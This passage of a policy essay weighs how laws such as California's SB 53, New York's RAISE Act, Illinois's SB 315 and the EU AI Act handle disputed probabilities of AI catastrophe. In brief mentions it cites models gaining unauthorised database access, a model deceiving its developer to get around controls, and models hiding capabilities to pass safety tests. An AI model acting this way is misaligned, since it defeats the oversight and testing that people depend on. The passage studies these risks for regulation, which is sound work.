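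A second, independent argument can greatly lower the estimated risk. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to about two in a billion. CERN's report on black holes used three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team look for danger while another makes a neutral assessment. Without such checks, quoting ever smaller probabilities is pointless. A physicist once spoke of a risk from the CERN collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) observes that the upper limit on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

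The correction matters less for larger probabilities, unless the argument is quite likely to be wrong, as arguments about AI may well be. Suppose the sceptic admits a 10% chance that her reasoning is mistaken, and would put the risk at 5% if it were. Her overall estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.59%, which is high enough for her to support the moderate duty. The worried expert should also allow for error. If his reasoning has a 30% chance of being mistaken, and he would put the risk at 1% if so, his estimate falls from 25% to 17.8%, and he should prefer the duty to a ban.

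### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose risk thresholds for the most advanced AI systems. A threshold might state that releasing a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They see several advantages. A company that sets its limit beforehand cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Limits in the same units, such as expected deaths, would stop it from being strict about one danger and lax about another. The regulator also would not have to prescribe safety measures that may soon be out of date.

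But the company would usually produce the estimate and would have a strong incentive to make it low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the reasoning or make their own estimates, and that companies ask separate assessors to judge each step towards a disaster. An assessor who sees only one step, such as acquiring a pathogen, can't easily steer the overall estimate. Still, companies know what their systems can do while governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information an estimate needs. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a system can do, because tests of capability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

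Other industries offer little help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, yet the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. A limit also needs a defined scope. If it applies to each AI system separately, 20 systems that each carry a 0.1% risk would all pass, although together they could carry a risk of nearly 2%. If it applies to the increase in risk, it needs a baseline. A company that included its competitors' expected systems in that baseline could justify releasing a dangerous system because competitors were likely to release similar ones.

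Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers had made little progress towards risk thresholds and still mostly used capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for makers of biological weapons are too loose to enforce consistently, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

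*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the missing numbers. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the total with and without AI. In their central case, a highly capable model that is open to the public adds about $68 billion of harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which California's and New York's AI laws count an event as catastrophic. To get the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were open to the public.

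These figures are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including how far each kind of restricted access reduces harm. They start from the world's annual losses from cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they leave out the benefits of AI for defence. The laws' $1 billion threshold also applies to a single incident, whereas about 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, which may be very costly in total without any single attack being a catastrophe. Large changes in these assumptions don't alter the finding that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, but they can change the conclusion about restricted access.

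They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set any number. For cyberattacks, they propose a trigger based on whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. They say they would keep this trigger even if the dollar figures changed. The most detailed attempt to set a risk threshold therefore ended by recommending a capability threshold. Outsiders could already check whether a model meets it, but no authority yet has the power to enforce it across companies.

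### From worst cases to credible evidence

American environmental law has dealt with rare disasters mainly by requiring agencies to analyse them in writing. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for cases where important information was missing and the agency could not reasonably obtain it. An agency that wanted to go ahead had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court applied the rule to a plan for an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. The court required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo there, although the Corps thought this too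 remote to analyse.

Agencies complained that anyone can imagine something worse, and the Council replaced the rule in 1986. The new version required agencies to say what information was missing, summarise the "existing credible scientific evidence", and evaluate the possible effects by methods that scientists generally accept. It explicitly covered catastrophic effects of low probability, and an agency had to discuss them even if it did not know the probability, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "based on pure conjecture".

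The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents feared for a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court reversed a lower court's order for a worst-case analysis, holding that the Act had never required one and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons to drop the requirement. The Court added that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones, so an agency that honestly described a possible catastrophe could still go ahead.

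The 1986 rule no longer applies, because the Council rescinded all its regulations under the Act in 2025 after President Trump told it to propose doing so. Agencies now rely on their own procedures. The Act still requires them to discuss "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but *Robertson* makes it hard to argue that the Act requires more. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an impact statement should cover. An agency can probably now omit an improbable catastrophe more easily than at any time since 1978.

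### Pfizer and Kalkar

European courts have used credibility tests to decide what governments may or must do. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had first raised the concern.

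In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The court set no minimum probability, but it held that governments may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, one that rests on conjecture without scientific verification. They may act before the risk is proven, as long as the available scientific data adequately support it. They may also reject their advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

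In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by opponents of a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar to the law under which the state licensed it. The court refused to demand absolute safety, because that would rule out almost every technology that needs a licence. It held that the state must require enough precaution to make damage practically impossible, judged by the latest science. If engineers cannot yet build the precautions that science calls for, the state must refuse the licence. The court also held that everyone in society has to bear the *residual risk* that lies beyond the limits of "practical reason".

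*Kalkar* left open which scientists' views licensing authorities must consider. In 1985, in a case about a reactor planned at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that authorities may not simply follow the prevailing scientific opinion and must consider every scientifically defensible view.

### A minority of qualified experts

Suppose nine of ten qualified experts put the chance that a technology will cause a disaster at one in 10 million, while the tenth puts it at 5% and has published an argument that the others dispute but have not refuted. The legal limit is one in 10,000. The average of the ten estimates is about 0.5%, which exceeds the limit, but the median is one in 10 million, which is well below it. The NRC's policy calls for mean estimates, which would give a worried minority a great deal of influence, but only if the analysts include its figure.

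A credibility test requires the nine experts to engage with the tenth's argument, not just outvote her. The 1978 American rule would probably have required the agency to describe the disaster she warned of, and the 1986 rule would have done so if she had used generally accepted methods. That condition could exclude much of the case for AI catastrophe, since there is no generally accepted way to study systems that don't yet exist. Under *Pfizer*, a government could side with her if data supported her argument, but it would not have to. She would have the strongest position under *Kalkar* and *Wyhl*, because the authority would have to consider her view and refuse the licence unless it could treat the danger as practically excluded.

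AI companies have begun to write credibility tests of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that counts a catastrophe only if it is "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway to it and a threat scenario that testers can simulate. The developer concentrates on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Testers can simulate a hacker using an AI system more easily than a future system escaping human control, so this test may exclude the danger that worries some experts most.

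Phillips-Robins objects that any plausibility threshold ultimately depends on numbers. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable, he writes, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not, and only the figures can explain the difference. He is right when the choice is between a moderate duty and a ban, because a ban is so much more burdensome. The objection has less force when credibility triggers only a minor duty, such as answering the tenth expert's argument in public or running the test she proposes. Such a duty could be worthwhile even if her 5% is far too high, and the results might show which of the ten experts is closest to the truth.

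## How AI laws write duties against catastrophe

Lawmakers have begun to impose duties on AI developers because of catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the European Union regulates similar models under its AI Act. These laws give figures for things officials can measure, such as the computing power used to build a model, but they describe likelihood in words, without a numerical probability.

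### Four laws and one device

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law of this kind, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

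This definition settles what a developer has to plan for, and two size thresholds determine which developers have most of the duties. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer above both thresholds must publish a safety framework even if it believes its models could never hurt anyone, so an official can apply the law without having any view about p.

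New York's legislature first passed a different bill. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It is stricter in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the risk and must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers may not operate in the state until they have filed a statement of who owns them.

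Illinois used the same definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and added a yearly audit by an independent firm. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The European rules have a wider scope. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers models with "systemic risk", which means actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread on a large scale. It sets no minimum for deaths or monetary damage. Under Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a model is presumed to belong to this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

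| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of others that the Commission designates |
| Size of harm | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California | Large-scale harm, with no figure |
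| Word for likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" | Same as California | Same as California | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" |
| Main action | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents in 15 days | Publish and follow a detailed framework; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 72 hours | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
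| Proof | Developer's own reports | Developer's own reports | Yearly independent audit | Developer shows that it follows an approved code or uses other adequate means |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Ownership statements from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Article 55 in force since August 2025 |

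Federal law could still override the three state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over such laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so that would have to come from Congress or the courts. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in the summer of 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar (Daily Herald). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California had tried to answer.

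SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York may also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

### What counts as likely enough

SB 53 defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". A harm is foreseeable if a sensible person could anticipate it, which is close to the older plausibility tests and sets no minimum probability. "Material" is harder to interpret. American securities law requires companies to disclose material facts, and in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a California court adopted that approach, a 0.1% chance of a million deaths would probably be material, while a 0.1% chance of harm just above the statutory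 threshold might not be.

Different wording could have excluded the risk under either of the regulator's experts' estimates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the original RAISE bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" means more likely than not, a 25% risk and a 0.1% risk both fail the test. Lawyers sometimes use the phrase more loosely, so a court might not have read it that way, but developers would have had an argument for doing nothing.

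The severity threshold also reduces the disagreement, because 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is far less than the existential catastrophe that the experts' estimates cover. A sceptic about extinction may readily accept that AI could help criminals carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack, so a law with a low threshold can win the support of people who would never agree about extinction. However, a developer may satisfy such a law with a careful plan for cyberattacks and a cursory one for losing control of its models.

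### Two firms under SB 53

Suppose two developers are large enough for all of SB 53's duties to apply. The sceptical firm puts the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe, as the law defines it, at 0.1% over the next few years. The worried firm puts the chance for its own models at 25%. Both have to do the following:

- publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, secure unreleased models and manage the risks of using models internally;
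- review it every year, and justify any important change in public within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report serious incidents, and give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously.

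The contents can differ greatly. The sceptical firm might write that it will treat a model as dangerous only if the model enables people with no training to make a known pathogen. It could then run a few tests, find that its new model falls far short of this, and release it. The worried firm might set its threshold at any measurable help to trained biologists, and promise not to release a model that crosses it until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Both firms comply, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards but does not set how strict they must be.

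Neither firm has to state a probability, hire an outside tester or hold back a model. The worried firm could release a model that it thought had a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, as long as its framework allowed this and it didn't mislead anyone about the danger. It might still face lawsuits, since SB 53 leaves the rest of the law in place. The statute avoids the dispute over p by letting each developer act on its own estimate.

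Once a firm has published its framework, it has to follow it. If the worried firm skips an outside test that it promised, the attorney general can seek a penalty, but the sceptical firm can skip the same test without penalty because it never promised one. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. The penalty is also small. California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, while a firm with $500 million in annual revenue would lose $5 million from a delay that cut its revenue for the year by 1%.

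Probability also matters in enforcement, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. When qualified experts disagree as much as the regulator's do, a court might well accept either figure as reasonable. But if the sceptical firm's own risk team had concluded that the risk was 25% and the firm published 0.1%, the attorney general could win by showing that the firm had misrepresented what it knew, without proving which number was right.

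The evidence for that would probably come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe the firm's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. If a firm punishes such an employee and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one she has to meet, that it would have done the same anyway.

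### Reasonable care

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol, but following it would not have protected them if the protocol fell short of reasonable care.

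American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person is careless if she fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the loss, L, multiplied by the amount, P, by which the precaution reduces its probability:

B < P × L.

The regulator made this same comparison between no duty and her moderate duty, so the break-even point is again 0.2%. A firm may leave the precaution out under the sceptic's estimate, but doing so is clearly careless under the worried expert's. Juries seldom calculate this exactly, and they also consider what other firms do, but a judge or jury applying SB 1047 would still have had to take a side in a dispute that SB 53 avoids.

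A major advantage of SB 1047 is that a firm could not have lowered its obligations by writing a lenient document. A sceptical firm would have had to take as much care as a court thought reasonable, whatever its own estimate of the risk. The drawback is that the firm could not have known in advance which estimate a court would adopt. It might have taken every precaution that makes sense if the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, then learned years later that the law required those appropriate to 5%. Under SB 53, a firm knows its obligations because it writes most of them.

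One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by their size and cost, even if people used them for harmless purposes. After the veto he convened a working group, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53 put those ideas into law. It kept a size threshold but dropped the duty of reasonable care. The legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but that sentence imposes no duty, and nobody can sue a developer under the act for ignoring it.

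### Acceptable risk

European law requires more than a published framework. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks", and most of the detail is in a voluntary code that the largest developers can follow to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle in which a developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Signatories also commit to deciding on this basis whether to go ahead with a model at all (text of the commitments, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

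The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so here too its risk estimate affects what it must do. The sceptical firm can probably decide that a 0.1% risk is acceptable with few extra safeguards. The worried firm would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, unless it was willing to tell European officials that it regarded a 25% chance of catastrophe as acceptable. Unlike SB 53, the Code generally requires a firm to do more if its own estimate of the risk is high, even if it has made no other promise. This also gives a firm that wants to avoid the extra work a reason to produce a low estimate.

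The EU's Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to analyse the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, however unlikely they think them. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or people get around safeguards, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. The Code cites the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot fully measure, and directs developers to consider where current trends are heading. Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, so an official who reads several can see if one firm's estimate is far below the others'.

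In one part of the framework, a developer has to give an explicit numerical estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Experts disagree about these same kinds of evidence, but here the developer is forecasting its own models' capabilities, and anyone with access to the framework can check within a few years whether the forecast was right.

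### Standards that firms write themselves

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 against the objection that the firms it regulates decide how safe they have to be. They argue that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Better evidence would help with what the paper calls the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Singer and colleagues know the subject well, though some have interests in it. One now works for the California office that receives the reports, another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

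The reply works fairly well for disclosure. If five developers publish their thresholds, a legislator can see which is the laxest and ask why. The risk summaries may also show whether a firm is worried about cyberattacks or losing control, which is more useful than a single percentage. But SB 53 does not require developers to use the same tests, so their results may be hard to compare. Developers can also redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security if published.

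Verification is the weaker part of these laws. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that date gave a very young auditing industry time to grow. The final version dropped the audits. Illinois included audits in SB 315, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a firm manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

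The auditor in Illinois, however, checks whether a developer has complied with the act, and the act doesn't specify where a threshold should be. If the worried firm's framework allowed it to release a model with a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the auditor could truthfully report that the firm had followed it. Akerman compares the Illinois act loosely to securities law, under which companies disclose the facts and buyers decide for themselves. But most of the people an engineered pandemic might kill can't refuse the risk, as an investor can by not buying shares.

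SB 53 would also often not require developers to report the kinds of incidents that have already happened. Singer and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, and that models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, stolen models and loss of control count as critical incidents only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm counts only if it reaches the catastrophic threshold. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and cost $10 million would therefore probably go unreported, although the regulator could learn a great deal about p from near misses like this. Singer and colleagues say that California will need to make sure it receives enough information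 about serious incidents.

### Cost and timing

Critics object that these laws already require too much. By September 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed it unless it was amended (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to late changes in the bill.

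If sceptics are right that catastrophe is very unlikely, the cost of complying with the law can exceed the benefit. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a billion-dollar incident at 0.1% a year. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, so a compliance programme that costs $5 million a year loses money even if it removes the whole risk. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the average catastrophe would have to cost $50 billion for the programme to break even. If the chance were 25% a year, removing a tenth of the risk would save an average of $25 million a year, even if each catastrophe cost only the $1 billion needed to count as one. The law requires the same paperwork in both cases, so most of it is wasted if the sceptics are right.

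The laws may also come too early. There is no agreed method for setting danger thresholds, so a legislature that makes firms publish them now may give official standing to guesses. Singer and colleagues accept that acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies. Size may also be a poor guide to danger. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and many models above the threshold may prove harmless. A firm that operates nationally will have to meet a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in two others, file separate ownership statements and help fund two state offices. Safety staff will do some of this work in time they could have spent testing models.

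Supporters can answer part of this. Only firms with over $500 million in revenue bear the main costs, and a $5 million programme is at most 1% of that. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds little to what they spend. But if the law changes little, it also does little to prevent a catastrophe. The best argument for acting now is that firms could drop voluntary commitments when competition gets harder, and the law would require them to do so publicly and explain why.

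The critics' case is stronger against audits than against incident reports. Incident reporting costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, and even a sceptic would want to know when it does. Audits cost money every year, and the experts in RAND's Delphi study rated compulsory ones among the least promising measures. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House doesn't show that the act is worth its cost. Some legislators may have voted for it to prevent disasters and others to head off something stricter, which Mongin would count as spurious agreement.

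### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A more demanding law could require a developer to make a safety case before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. It would support this claim with tests of each stage of making one, explain why the tests would have detected the ability if the model had it, and show that its safeguards would still work if the tests were wrong. Reviewers would then look for the weakest step in the argument.

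A compulsory safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement would, because the developer may not go ahead until it has persuaded the reviewers that its model is safe. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model without proving that it is safe, and the state has to prove that the developer broke the act.

Suppose reviewers must be satisfied that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The sceptic is satisfied from the start. The worried expert starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and must get below odds of 1 to 99, so she needs evidence more than 33 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Suppose also that every safe model passes a test. If only one dangerous model in 100 passes, a pass lowers her estimate to about 0.3%, and she can approve the release. If one dangerous model in 20 could pass, perhaps by hiding what it can do, a pass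 lowers her estimate only to about 1.6%, and she should refuse. The two experts don't have to agree on p, but the developer must produce evidence strong enough for the more worried one.

When tests are poor, a compulsory safety case can come close to a ban. This protects the public if the worried expert is right. If the sceptic is right, more than 999 of every 1,000 models that reviewers turn away would have been harmless, and people lose any good those models might have done.

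The EU has shifted the burden of proof on a smaller question, whether a model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission must reject the argument if the provider cannot demonstrate this. Below that threshold, the Commission generally bears the burden and has to justify designating a model by reference to listed criteria. A provider that loses the argument has to test its model and manage the risks but may still sell it, so a mistaken classification does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

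## Duties that tighten when evidence arrives

A mistaken ban does so much damage that a legislature may want evidence before it imposes one. It can write the ban into law now but have it apply only if a stated sign of danger appears. People who work on AI policy call this an *if-then commitment*. In the version Holden Karnofsky describes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if an AI model can do some dangerous thing, its developer must have certain safeguards in place and must delay the model until they are ready.

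People can support the same commitment today without agreeing on how likely the dangerous ability is to appear, as long as they agree on what a developer should do if it does. Those who expect the ability soon will think the commitment brings strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later, or never, will think the commitment requires little more than running tests.

### From a sign to a response

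Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model has this ability if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. This figure is the chance of success for someone who tries, which is a different quantity from p, so the sceptic and the worried expert could both accept it.

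Somebody then has to test for the ability. Ideally, researchers would give the model to one group of novices, give another group only textbooks and search engines, and see how many people in each built a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI system to learn where novices get stuck. Most often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through a real project, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous.

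Because tests are imperfect, a commitment can include a buffer that requires the developer to act when the ability seems near. A wider buffer catches more dangerous models but also holds back more harmless ones.

Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may release it only in ways that stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model.

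Enforcement was the weakest part in 2024, since companies mostly policed themselves. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold against a large commercial opportunity, and he wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. In the meantime, he accepted escape clauses that let a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. He also thought the approach was unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents.

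### Monitoring as a fourth option

The regulator can add an if-then commitment to her three options. Suppose monitoring costs 0.2 units. If a catastrophe is coming, the tests catch it 90% of the time, early enough for her to impose the ban. If the technology is safe, there is a 1% chance of a false alarm, and she bans something harmless. The expected loss is

0.2 + p(0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000) + (1 − p)(0.01 × 100) = 1.2 + 189p.

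| Option | Expected loss | If p = 0.1% | If p = 25% | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 1,000p | 1 | 250 | below 0.15% |
| Moderate duty | 1 + 500p | 1.5 | 126 | never |
| Monitoring, then a ban if the alarm sounds | 1.2 + 189p | 1.39 | 48.45 | 0.15% to 52% |
| Ban now | 100 | 100 | 100 | above 52% |

Monitoring beats the moderate duty by both experts' estimates, so if they agreed to replace one with the other, their unanimity would not be spurious. It also wins under both maximin and minimax regret, which favoured different options when the regulator had only three. The sceptic would still slightly prefer no duty. (If the regulator can combine monitoring with the moderate duty, the combination is better than monitoring alone once p exceeds about 1.1%.)

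The worried expert, at 25%, should care most about catastrophes the tests miss, while the sceptic, at 0.1%, should care most about false alarms. If the tests caught fewer than about 67% of catastrophes, the worried expert would want the ban at once, and below about 56% would prefer even the moderate duty to monitoring. If the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the sceptic would prefer the moderate duty, but if it fell to 0.5%, she would prefer monitoring to doing nothing. A wider buffer therefore makes the commitment more attractive to the worried expert and less attractive to the sceptic.

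A harder problem is that once the alarm sounds, a sceptic who signed the commitment sincerely would want to get out of it. By Bayes' rule, the worried expert's estimate rises from 25% to about 97%, but the sceptic's rises from 0.1% to only about 8%, because she thinks about 11 in 12 alarms are false. At 8%, the expected loss is about 42 units under the moderate duty and 100 under the ban. Either someone else has to enforce the ban, or the test has to be better. With a false-alarm rate below about 0.36%, an alarm would raise the sceptic's estimate above 19.8%, and she would support the ban too.

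### What waiting is worth

Monitoring lets people wait while keeping the chance to act. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why keeping that chance has its own value. Someone who preserves wild land can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. If better information about the land is coming, only someone who has preserved it can make full use of that information. Economists call this extra benefit *option value*. An analyst who compares only today's expected costs and benefits leaves it out and will approve too much development.

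Suppose the regulator thinks it equally likely that p is 0.1% or 25%, and she will learn which from research within a year. If she must choose one of her original three options now and keep it, the moderate duty is best, with an expected loss of 63.75. If she can wait, she will do nothing if p is 0.1% and impose the ban if it is 25%. Her expected loss is then 50.5, so waiting is worth 13.25 units.

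That figure assumes that nothing irreversible happens during the year. A later ban can't undo harm that occurs before the research is finished. If p is 25% and more than about 12% of the danger falls within the waiting period, the regulator does better to impose the moderate duty immediately. Monitoring has the same limit, because an alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for the ban to work.

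Whether an action can be reversed also helps determine whether it should wait. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can remove the safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer discusses a commitment not to publish the weights of a model that has the dangerous ability, which would delay only the irreversible step. Option value can also count against precautions. If a ban breaks up research teams that would take a decade to rebuild, lifting it the following year would not restore them.

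### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named the evidence dilemma that SB 53 is meant to ease. AI systems can improve suddenly, before anyone has good evidence about the risks, so a government that waits for strong evidence may have no time left to protect people.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors lean towards waiting, at least when a policy is "highly committal", and hold that the risk behind such a policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. They also want research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A high standard makes most sense for measures like the ban, which would waste 99 units if the sceptic is right. Governments can set a high standard and still plan their responses in advance. Bommasani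 and his co-authors asked for a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or harm, to policy responses, and Transformer pointed out how closely this resembles an if-then commitment.

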